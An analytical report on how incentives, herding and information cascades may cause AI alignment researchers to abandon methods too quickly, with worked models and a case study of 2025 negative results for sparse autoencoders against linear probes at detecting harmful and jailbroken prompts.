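# How funding, publication and status pressures amplify the abandonment of alignment methods

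## What does it mean for a field to overcorrect?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers divide their time among many methods, which are specific techniques or research programmes for producing the intended behaviour or checking for it. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Sparse autoencoders are a way of reading what goes on inside a model. Often, somebody publishes a disappointing result, the estimated value of a method drops, and some of its people and money go elsewhere. Research ought to work like that, but the effort spent on a method can fall by more or less than the drop in its estimated value justifies.

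A field overcorrects when effort on a method falls further than the evidence warrants. How far it should fall depends on the alternatives and on how many people were working on the method to begin with, so the fall need not match the percentage drop in the method's estimated value. If a method loses a fifth of its estimated value and another does the same job almost as well with fewer resources, it may be sensible for nearly everybody to switch. If no other method does that job, perhaps nobody should leave. A method that had too many people working on it should lose some of them even on fairly weak evidence.

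### The terms, with numbers

A *measured reassessment* is a lowered estimate of a method's value that states its scope and leaves room for some further work. For example, a team might write that the method did badly at one task on two models, and that the team will cut its group from ten people to three. A *collective exit* is the departure of most of the people and money behind a method within a short time. The term is descriptive, and a collective exit may be correct. *Amplification* is the part of a fall in effort that comes from incentives and imitation rather than from evidence about the method. *Overcorrection* is a fall in effort larger than the evidence warrants.

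Amplification and overcorrection often occur together, but they are different and can occur separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time people count as one) work on a method when a bad result comes out. Amplification is the number of FTEs who would have stayed if everyone had responded only to the evidence, minus the number who actually stay. Overcorrection is the number the evidence warrants, minus the number who actually stay.

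| What happens | Warranted | Would stay on the evidence alone | Actually stay | Amplification | Overcorrection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People weigh the result well and act on it | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Incentives and imitation drive out most of the rest | 25 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Habit holds people back, and incentives push them out | 25 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Everybody independently misreads the result | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
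| The method turns out to be nearly worthless | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the pressures help. Researchers have skills, code and pride tied up in a method, so they may leave it too slowly on their own, and a push from funders or fashion can bring the number who leave to about the right level. The fourth row shows that a field can also overcorrect without herding, just because a result was easy to misunderstand.

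Of these three headcounts, only the number of people who actually stay can be observed, and even that is hard to get. The other two are judgements about what would have happened or should have happened, so a claim that a field overcorrected always has to be argued rather than measured directly. The best one can do is look at when people left, the reasons they gave, how funding shifted and what the people who stayed went on to find.

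### Three things that look like overcorrection

The first is justified abandonment, the last row of the table, where the evidence against a method was strong enough that researchers were right to leave. Their decision should be judged by what they knew at the time. Whether the method later revives doesn't prove them right or wrong, because new models or cheaper computing may have changed its prospects in the meantime, and a method nobody works on won't produce good results.

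Absorption is harder to spot. A successful technique can stop being a research topic and become something everyone uses without comment, so fewer people say they "work on" it while more people use it. *Methodology*, the page that explains how a yearly survey of technical AI safety sorts its material into research agendas, describes one agenda, "iterative alignment" (the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs), as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Anyone who searched for that agenda's leaders would find almost nobody and might conclude that the work had died. To tell absorption from exit, one has to count use, for instance in companies' ordinary testing and training, as well as papers with the method's name in the title.

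Researchers may also change their minds about what they want to achieve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. The same article reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both men changed their view of how much the world needs a whole class of work, without reporting that a particular technique had failed an experiment. After a shift of this kind, every method serving the old aim should lose researchers, including methods with no bad results. If only the method with the bad result shrinks, a change of aims is a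 poor explanation.

### Four pressures

Four pressures could turn a partial shift away from a method into general abandonment. Negative results attract attention, and readers may draw broader conclusions than the experiment supports. Funders who lower a method's priority move grants elsewhere, and the groups that remain may then have too little money to continue. A researcher who stays with an unfashionable method may get fewer job offers, find fewer collaborators and lose standing. When leading researchers leave a method, it loses their mentoring and the credibility they gave it.

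All four pressures can also convey information about a method's merits. A leading researcher who abandons one has probably seen more of its failures than anyone else, and a junior colleague who follows may be reasoning well. The presence of a pressure is therefore only weak evidence that a field has overcorrected.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and baselines

Much of the recent argument about abandonment concerns how two ways of reading a language model compare. A language model processes text as lists of numbers called activations. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has an obvious meaning.

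A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to detect one labelled property in the activations. Suppose the list had three numbers and researchers wanted to flag harmful requests. They would collect a few thousand requests, label each one harmful or harmless, and let an algorithm choose three weights that separate the two groups, say 0, 2 and 1. For a new request with activations 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, the probe computes 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 2.6. If the threshold is 1, the probe flags the request. A probe takes very little compute, but it needs labelled examples and detects only the property that was labelled.

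A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the whole list of activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates the list *x* by a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed pattern from the dictionary and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the text. Training penalises errors in the approximation and, in the standard version, also penalises large values of *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. For a sentence about a bridge in fog, perhaps 50 features out of 50,000 would be active. A researcher then looks at other texts that activate the same features and finds that one responds to bridges and another to weather. Unlike a probe, an SAE might reveal features that nobody had thought to look for.

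A *baseline* is the simpler technique against which researchers compare a method. Suppose a detector built on an SAE catches 90 of 100 harmful requests. That result looks poor if a linear probe catches 95 with the same number of false alarms, but impressive if the probe catches only 60. The judgment also depends on the *downstream task*, the job on which the two are compared. In 2025, SAEs lost comparisons of this kind on some practical tasks. Losing to a probe at detecting a known property is strong evidence against using SAEs for that purpose, but much weaker evidence against using them to search for unknown properties.

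### A small field with few decision-makers

Several features of the alignment field should make it sensitive to the four pressures, the most basic being its small size. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 FTEs in 2022. When he repeated the exercise in 2025, he estimated about 600, plus about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He listed about 70 technical organisations and guessed each one's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published output.

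McAleese acknowledges that the result is rough. It counts staff at organisations that focus on safety, so it misses academics who do relevant work under another name. Readers quickly found errors. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. His 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 one lacked, so some of the doubling probably reflects a better search. His growth curve also assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, which makes the figures for early years too high.

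No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would take it from 600 people to about 720. At that rate, a falling share of papers or projects is not enough to show that people left a method. If 30 people work on a method in a field of 600, and the same 30 are still there two years later, their share has dropped from 5% to about 3.5%.

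The survey behind *Methodology* divides the field into about 70 agendas. Dividing 600 people by 70 gives fewer than nine per agenda. The average is crude, since people can belong to several agendas and a few agendas are huge, but it suggests that many have only a handful of people. Such an agenda can lose a third of its workforce when three people leave. *Methodology* also says that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Where a shared leader is the main bond, the group could dissolve if that leader changes their mind, even if the method's prospects have barely changed.

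Money is more concentrated than people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for public grant proposals, profiles 13 funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million in 2025, roughly 70% of the total of about $566 million I get by adding up the bulletin's figures for that year. The share is only approximate because the bulletin warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice, and it has no 2025 figure for two of the funders. Some funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main backers, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But that fund has its own panel of recommenders, so its views about methods may still differ from Coefficient's.

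Few people make these decisions. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire on those teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to pay for dozens or hundreds of full-time people. That post was written to recruit grantmakers, so it may overstate their influence, but even dozens of people would be a noticeable part of a field with several hundred researchers.

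Funding is also rising very fast. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. One recent grant of $160 million nearly equals the 2024 total. When budgets triple, a funder can back a new favourite without taking money from an old one, which ought to weaken the pressure from grant reallocation. However, Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint and expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of its most important bets, so a method can still lose the competition for grantmakers' attention when there is plenty of money.

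A few company teams employ a large part of the field. McAleese's 2025 list has 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column reprinted in Mint, gives a figure of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai compiled that figure for the column from public profiles. It included temporary fellows and bug bounty participants, but three of the companies still said the figure was too low. The gap between McAleese's total of 85 and Glass.ai's 373 comes mostly from different definitions of safety work. On either count, a decision by one team lead can redirect a sizeable fraction of the people in the world who have both the expertise for a given method and access to the most capable models.

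Newcomers mostly learn what established researchers choose to teach. MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London, has supported over 500 researchers with more than 100 mentors since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*. MATS's *Summer 2026* explains that each stream groups fellows and mentors around a shared research agenda, and that fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Garg, writing from the applicant's side in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". By MATS's own figures, 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. The programme now runs three fellowships a year. If a mentor drops a method, the next intake, a few months later, may have no stream that teaches it.

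Much of the field's argument takes place on forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a post can circulate widely before any reviewed paper exists, or instead of one. *Methodology* surveyed all the year's Alignment Forum posts alongside preprints. A reply under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an analysis in which new forum posts and preprints on alignment grew from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, with the forum posts growing much faster. Forums can also correct errors quickly. Readers corrected McAleese's headcounts in the comments far sooner than a journal would have. But comments are voluntary and uneven, and *Methodology* describes technical critiques of research agendas as "somewhat rare", so when a prominent critique of a method appears, readers may have few others to compare it with.

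## How can a group abandon a method that is still worth some work?

A researcher who has read one prominent critique of a method and can't find many others to compare it with can also look at what colleagues do. If two good teams have just dropped the method, they probably had reasons, and it is sensible to take that into account. Economists showed in the early 1990s that people who all reason this way can make the same mistake together. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) mentions academics who choose a "hot" topic as one group that may behave this way.

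In his main example, a hundred people have to choose between restaurants A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The next person can work out what that tip was, and it cancels her own tip for B. That leaves only the initial 51%, so she goes to A too. The third person realises that she would have gone to A with either tip, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

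Banerjee calls the harm that copying does to later people a "herd externality". If the second person had acted on her own tip and chosen B, the third person and everyone after would have followed her.

### Copying decisions without seeing the evidence

An information cascade occurs when people who decide in turn copy earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often a cascade leads to the wrong choice. The model covers any practice that people can adopt or reject. Here, the practice is an alignment method, and researchers decide in turn whether to stay with it.

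Suppose the method is worth staying with, but everyone initially gives that a 50% chance. Each researcher runs a private experiment that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Researchers can see earlier decisions but not the experiments behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Ana decides first and has only her own experiment to go on. She stays with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3.

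Ben has seen Ana's decision. If she left, he leaves too when his own experiment went badly, and tosses the coin when it went well, because the two results cancel. So if Ana left, Ben leaves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the chance that both leave is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. By the same reasoning, the chance that both stay is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they disagree.

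Now suppose both have left and it is Chen's turn. Ana certainly had a bad result, because she left. Ben's departure is weaker evidence, because he may have tossed a coin. Even if Chen's own experiment went well, the two departures outweigh it, and by Bayes' rule the method has only a 43% chance of being worthwhile. Chen therefore leaves whatever the experiment showed. Dana, who comes next, knows this, so she learns nothing from Chen's decision. She faces the same choice and leaves too, as does everyone after her.

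If Ana and Ben disagree, Chen is in the same position Ana was in, and the process begins again. The total chance that everyone wrongly leaves is therefore 0.195 + 0.21 × 0.195 + 0.21² × 0.195 + …, which equals 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.247.

So the group has roughly a 25% chance of abandoning a good method. Adding more researchers hardly changes this, because those who join the cascade contribute no information. If 11 researchers shared their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time, and a larger group would be wrong less often. If each experiment has accuracy *p*, the chance of a wrong cascade is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], which is 37% when *p* is 0.6 and 6% when it is 0.9.

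A slightly better-informed leader can make a group's decisions worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the person with the most accurate information decides first, everyone else follows immediately. Suppose Ana's experiment were right 71% of the time and the others' 70%. Ben would have no reason to overrule her, so the whole group would be wrong whenever she was, which is 29% of the time. The group can do better if the best-informed person speaks late, because that person is the most likely to break a mistaken cascade. But the best-informed people have the least to gain from waiting, so they will often go first.

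Cascades are also fragile. Since a cascade rests on the experiments of a couple of people, one public result slightly weaker than a single private experiment is enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again. In the paper's simulations with 75% accuracy, the chance that a group of 1,000 ends up in the right cascade rises from 81% with no public information to 86% with an average of one public result, and to 98% with ten. But a noisy public result released before anyone has decided can make some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative. The paper's example is oat bran, which became popular after early medical reports that it lowered cholesterol. A new study contradicted those reports and ended the fad, and a later study suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

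The same process can also draw people into a method. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) use herding to study how massive investment in new technologies can end in a severe downturn. If researchers crowded into a method mainly because others had, a mass departure may partly undo the earlier mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the use of a hybrid corn among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. The corn yielded three times as much as their old seed, and the share of growers using it reached 60% in 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse, so their collective exit seems justified.

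The model fits alignment research poorly where researchers publish their experiments. When people can see each other's evidence as well as their decisions, a long enough run of good results will eventually bring them back to a method they abandoned. The model also allows only two choices, while a team can cut a project from ten people to six. The size of the cut reveals how strong the team's evidence was, and the paper cites a result that groups generally converge on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. The model fits better when a company quietly closes a project and outsiders see only the closure.

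A cascade is a poor explanation if the people who left late had run their own tests and got bad results, and if those with good results mostly stayed. It is also less plausible if strong public evidence for the method brings nobody back, because such evidence should break a pure cascade. Lack of money or fear for one's career can keep people away even after they change their minds.

### Hearing one result four times

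The cascade model assumes that people reason correctly. They know, for instance, that Chen's departure gives them no new evidence. Real people often miss this and count the same evidence more than once.

A group might start with even odds that a method is worthwhile, then get a negative result that is three times as likely if the method is not worthwhile as if it is. That result has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so it lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:3, which is a confidence of 25%. At 25%, the method could easily deserve a small team.

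A researcher might see this result in a paper, a forum post, a newsletter and a talk, and treat the four as independent evidence. The odds would then become (1/3)⁴, or 1:81, and confidence would drop to about 1%. Hardly anyone would fund a method at 1%, but confidence would be 25% if the researcher had counted the result only once.

Four independent studies with the same result could justify the drop to 1%. Most real cases lie in between, because a follow-up with the same model and test will share many of the original's flaws. If each of the three later reports deserved a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1/3, the right answer would be about 20%. Departures are especially easy to count twice. When a team leaves because of a published result, its departure adds information only if the team knew something that wasn't in the paper.

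Asking people for their estimates over time should show whether they are double counting. If the estimates fall when the result first appears and hold steady through later restatements that contain no new data, people are not counting the result twice.

### Being wrong in company

Researchers also care about how others judge them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers can have good career reasons to copy other managers and ignore what they privately know, even though this is inefficient for society. In reputational herding, people follow the majority because being wrong alone harms a reputation more than being wrong together.

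In their model, two people decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which they are. An able person sees informative evidence, while the other kind sees only noise. Observers later learn how the investment turned out and judge each person's ability from the decision and the outcome. Able people in the model also tend to make the same errors, because they are looking at the same misleading facts. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the consequence as "share the blame".

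Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all researchers are able and that an able researcher's evidence is right 80% of the time. Two able researchers always see the same evidence, and everyone else is effectively guessing. Ana and Ben each judge the method, and observers take their decisions as honest reports of what they saw. The table shows the probability that observers then assign to the claim that Ben is able.

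| | Ben agreed with Ana | Ben disagreed with Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben was right | 65% | 53% |
| Ben was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Ben's standing falls sharply from the initial 50% if he is wrong alone, but only a little if Ana is wrong with him, because observers then suspect that something misled two able people.

Suppose Ana has left and Ben's evidence favours the method. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so he thinks the method is as likely to succeed as to fail. If he stays, his expected standing is halfway between 53% and 13%, or 33%. If he leaves and observers believe he is being honest, it is halfway between 65% and 46%, or about 55%. But observers soon realise that anyone in Ben's position would leave, so they stop drawing conclusions from his departure and his standing remains at 50%. That is still much better than 33%, so Ben leaves and nobody learns that his experiment went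 well.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, found that the assumption of shared errors is mostly unnecessary. Without it, Ben's reputation depends only on whether he turns out to be right. If the method's prospects were exactly even at the start, he has no reason to prefer staying or leaving. But if people initially gave the method a 45% chance, it is back at 45% after the two experiments cancel out, and leaving is better for his reputation. Shared errors seemed essential only because of the exact tie, which is a very special case. Reputational herding therefore needs weaker conditions than Scharfstein and Stein thought, and could occur even in a field that punishes lone errors no more than shared ones.

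Their comment also shows that reputational herding and ordinary cascades can produce identical behaviour, so one can't tell them apart by counting departures. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* suggests looking at who herds and when. In its model, people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own information more and can better withstand a mistake. People herd more when experts' information is highly correlated, whereas in an ordinary cascade one would expect correlation to reduce herding, since a colleague who has seen the same evidence as you has less to teach you. The paper tests its account on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability.

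An anonymous survey would be a simpler check for an alignment method. People in a cascade believe leaving is right, whereas people worried about their reputations may leave a method they privately think deserves more work. If anonymous answers matched public statements and decisions, it would be hard to argue that reputational herding explained the abandonment.

### How many people should have left?

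A group can also abandon a method when nobody is copying others or worrying about reputation. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that in 1787 the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of combustion over Lavoisier's chemistry by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment and the balance becomes 49 to 51. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the entire profession switches to Lavoisier's that afternoon. Each chemist has acted reasonably, but Kitcher calls the result "a badly-run community" because, when the evidence is so close, somebody should be working on each theory.

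He then asks how a community should divide its people between two methods, assuming that each extra person helps a method less than the one before. This report's example has 100 researchers, and a method's chance of success is its promise × (1 − e^(−*n*/30)), where *n* is the number of people working on it and promise is its chance of success with unlimited staff. As in Kitcher's simplified case, at most one method can succeed, so the chance that either does is the sum of the two chances.

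If both methods have a promise of 0.4, the best split is 50/50, and the total chance of success is about 0.65. Then bad news halves one method's promise to 0.2. People should move until one more person would add the same amount to either method. That happens when 0.4 × e^(−*n*/30) = 0.2 × e^(−(100 − *n*)/30), where *n* is now the number on the stronger method. This gives *n* = (100 + 30 × ln 2)/2, or about 60, so about ten people should move.

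| Stronger method | Weaker method | Total chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 0.487 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.493 |
| 78 | 22 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.386 |

The bad news has lowered the community's prospects from 0.65 to 0.49, and reassigning staff cannot reverse that drop. Under these assumptions, overreacting to the news does much more harm than underreacting. Compared with the best split, ignoring the news lowers the community's prospects by less than 0.01, while moving everyone off the weaker method lowers them by about 0.11. The weaker method's promise would have to fall from 0.4 to about 0.014 before everyone should leave it.

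The third row of the table shows what happens if researchers want a prize for making the discovery. Kitcher supposes that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, so each researcher chooses the method with the highest chance of success per person. Nobody gains by switching once 78 people are on the stronger method and 22 on the weaker. This means that 28 people switch when ten would be best, but 22 stay because each person's chance at the prize on the weaker method rises as others leave. Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, later developed this kind of argument for the priority rule, the convention that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first.

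These results depend on the assumptions, especially the size of the field. If both methods might succeed, independently of each other, the best split moves to about 65/35 and the total chance of success is about 0.44, compared with still only 0.39 if everyone leaves the weaker method. But with 20 researchers instead of 100, the same halving of promise means that everyone should leave, because the stronger method is still so short of people that each researcher adds more there. The chance of success is then 0.195 with all 20 on the stronger method and 0.170 with ten on each. This matters for alignment, where many methods have only a handful of people.

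Methods may also need a minimum team size. If neither method achieves anything until it has 15 people, and the formula applies only to people above that minimum, a 60/40 split still beats abandoning the weaker method, by 0.42 to 0.38. If the minimum is 25 people, abandoning the weaker method gives 0.37 and the best split gives only 0.35. Work that depends on expensive shared tools may well be like this. Kitcher got similar reversals from a formula in which returns rise slowly at first, speed up once there is a critical mass, and then level off. If even the whole workforce is too small to exhaust the better method's potential, everyone should work on that method.

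Large laboratories become important when a method needs a minimum number of researchers to be productive. One person who returns to a method nobody is working on achieves little, while a director who brings 20 people may make it productive at once. Kitcher therefore thinks that some local autocracy can help a community. But a director who takes 20 people away can also leave the remaining researchers below the minimum in a single day.

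The models also assume that researchers know roughly how promising each method is and how many people work on it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of the kind philosophers already make about evidence. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg's *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010) criticises both his and Strevens's models. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes their alternative, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn the value of each one only by trying it. Alignment researchers are probably more like these scientists. Few could estimate their method's promise to within a factor of two, which is the whole difference between the two methods in the table.

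The formula predicts that each remaining person will become more productive as a group shrinks, and one could check this without knowing anybody's promise. If output per person falls instead, the method probably depends on a critical mass, and the argument for keeping a modest group may no longer hold.

### When the evidence stops arriving

The worked example assumes the method's promise is known. In practice, researchers learn how promising a method is by working on it, so when they leave, they also stop producing the evidence that might show leaving was a mistake. In the 1950s a large study failed to find bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea returned in the 1980s and proved correct. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses this history to motivate a model of scientists who choose between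 methods, observe the results and learn from one another.

Suppose an established method solves 50% of problems and a new one would solve 55%, though nobody knows this yet. If a lab tries the new method on ten problems, it has a 26% chance of solving four or fewer. If everybody reads that result and uses whichever method has the better record so far, nobody tests the new method again and the group keeps using the worse one permanently. If four labs each try the new method on ten problems before hearing from the others, the chance that all four solve four or fewer is only about 0.5%.

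Zollman (2007) had already found in simulations that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it then takes longer to reach the right answer. The later paper finds two ways to keep several methods in use long enough to test them properly. A community can limit the flow of information, or its members can hold extreme beliefs that a few bad results won't change. Doing both is harmful because the scientists then keep disagreeing indefinitely. So a few stubborn people may be useful in a field where everyone reads the same forum, but less useful where groups rarely talk to each other.

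Later modelling work found that whether less communication helps depends on the size of the group, the difficulty of the problem and other details, and a real community can seldom tell which version of the model describes it. Temporary diversity has helped across a wider range of models. This supports keeping some people on a doubtful method for a while, but a funder cannot tell from it how many to keep or for how long.

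The danger is also smaller if other researchers keep testing the abandoned method for their own purposes, for example as a baseline in papers about its replacement, because they would still produce evidence about it after the specialists had left. If the method consistently performed worse than its replacement in these comparisons, Zollman's mechanism would not explain why it stayed abandoned.

### How one departure leads to another

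Each of these mechanisms can set off the next. A negative result circulates widely, and a grantmaker who hears it from several people counts it more than once and lowers the method's priority. A group loses its grant and cancels two posts. Junior researchers who stay now face fewer jobs and a greater risk of being wrong alone, so some leave. The group's leader no longer has the people to produce results that might win the money back, and eventually leaves too. Colleagues and grantmakers take that departure as new evidence against the method, though nobody has run a new experiment, and the cycle repeats. Studies of researchers' careers, and of fields whose leading scientists died, give some idea of how strong such links are in other sciences.

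The number of people who abandon a method depends heavily on how many others follow each person who leaves. Of the 50 people on the weaker method, ten should leave. Suppose each departure causes *g* further departures on average. The total is then 10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + …, or 10/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5, 20 people leave, and if it is 0.8, all 50 do. If it is 0.6, 25 leave and 25 remain. If the method needs more than 25 people to achieve anything, those who remain would be right to leave too, even though the original result justified only ten departures.

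In practice, *g* will change as people leave. It may fall because those who remain are often the most committed and face less competition for discoveries, and because a funder who likes neglected work may step in. It may also rise suddenly when a team drops below its minimum size or loses the only person who could train newcomers.

The timing of departures would help show whether such a loop was operating. If most people leave soon after the negative result and the departures then stop, they were probably responding to that result. A loop should produce later waves, each following a lost grant or a prominent researcher's exit, with no new bad results in between. Researchers with secure posts and their own money feel these pressures least, so if they left as quickly as everyone else, the loop probably had little effect.

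## How does one negative result come to stand for a whole method?

Such a loop starts with a negative result, and a lot depends on how much readers think the result covers. The best-documented example in alignment is a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that studies language models' internal activations to work out what the models compute. They reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The authors were hardly hostile to SAEs, since several of them had built Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which other groups also used for their tests.

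### What the DeepMind team tested

The team wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A detector had to flag the harmful intent even when the jailbreak succeeded, and the most important test used jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training.

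The researchers had a sensible reason to expect SAEs to do well. A linear probe on all the activations, called a dense probe, has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in the training data, such as the punctuation of the harmful examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do that. If those features correspond to concepts like danger or violence, the probe should also work better in new situations.

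The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation, drawing the harmful and harmless ones from two public collections. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from different sources than the training data. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two others only in the out-of-distribution set. The team also made harmless prompts that look harmful by putting harmful text inside innocent instructions. In training, the instruction might be to count the words in the text. In the out-of-distribution set, it might be to repeat the text in capitals.

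The scores are AUROCs, which give the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, the probe fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but out of distribution it was distinctly worse than the dense probe, which the team had expected it to beat.

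One suspected cause was that the SAEs had seen too little conversation, but training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's approximation of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower out of distribution than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were losing some information that the task needed.

SAEs did help find a flaw in the data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues from the data, so the dense probe could no longer rely on them either. They acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, though they think they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs.

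### The title and the text

Someone who reads only the post's title, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, learns that SAEs failed on several tasks and that a leading team is moving on. The team's own comparison covered only one task, and in the text the team says it is not committing to giving up on SAEs and calls the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". The team changed course because other groups had also found negative results, on other kinds of probing, on making a model forget things and on steering its output. SAEs also had known defects, such as missing features.

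The team still thought SAEs could help researchers debug mysterious behaviour, find flaws in datasets and generate hypotheses. It recommended further work on why SAEs fall short and said it might return to them if somebody made progress on that question. This reassessment is measured, but the team also speculated that the whole field is over-invested in SAEs, and wrote that they are unlikely to be a game-changer soon "and plausibly never will be". Those comments amount to advice for other researchers, and they go well beyond harmful prompts.

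The post's opening pages are also more negative about SAEs than its results section. They state that a probe needs about 20 SAE features to fit the training data and that single-feature probes are much worse. In the results section, five or more features largely close the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap generally remains, and the best single feature from a further-trained SAE comes close to the dense probe in some cases. Readers who stop early will overestimate how far SAEs fell short.

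Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which he thought wasn't really a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, he wrote, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He would have preferred a test in which a person looks at the features and rules out the irrelevant ones.

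One of the post's authors replied that this experiment alone had not changed his mind. He found it awkward to explain his overall change of view in the same post as one study that had contributed to it. But he thought the large gap still counted against SAEs, because people need to detect harmful intent.

Marks seems right about the theory. A perfect dictionary would contain misleading features as well as useful ones, and a small probe might rely on the misleading ones. Smith and colleagues partly concede this when they say they are now "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should win. But the result is clear enough for anyone who just wants to flag harmful requests, and they should use the dense probe.

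### The other negative results

A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had tested SAE probes where ordinary probes ought to struggle: with few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, or data that differed from the training set. For each of 113 classification datasets, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary classifiers, then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. The SAE probes brought no consistent improvement.

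One of their side experiments shows how much the result depends on the effort put into the baseline. When the SAE probes could combine information from the whole text, they won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%, a positive result that a team could have published had it stopped there. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token (a word or piece of a word). Once an ordinary probe could use the whole text too, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

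Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind post, and both studies relied on Gemma Scope, so treating the studies as fully independent would be mild double counting. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

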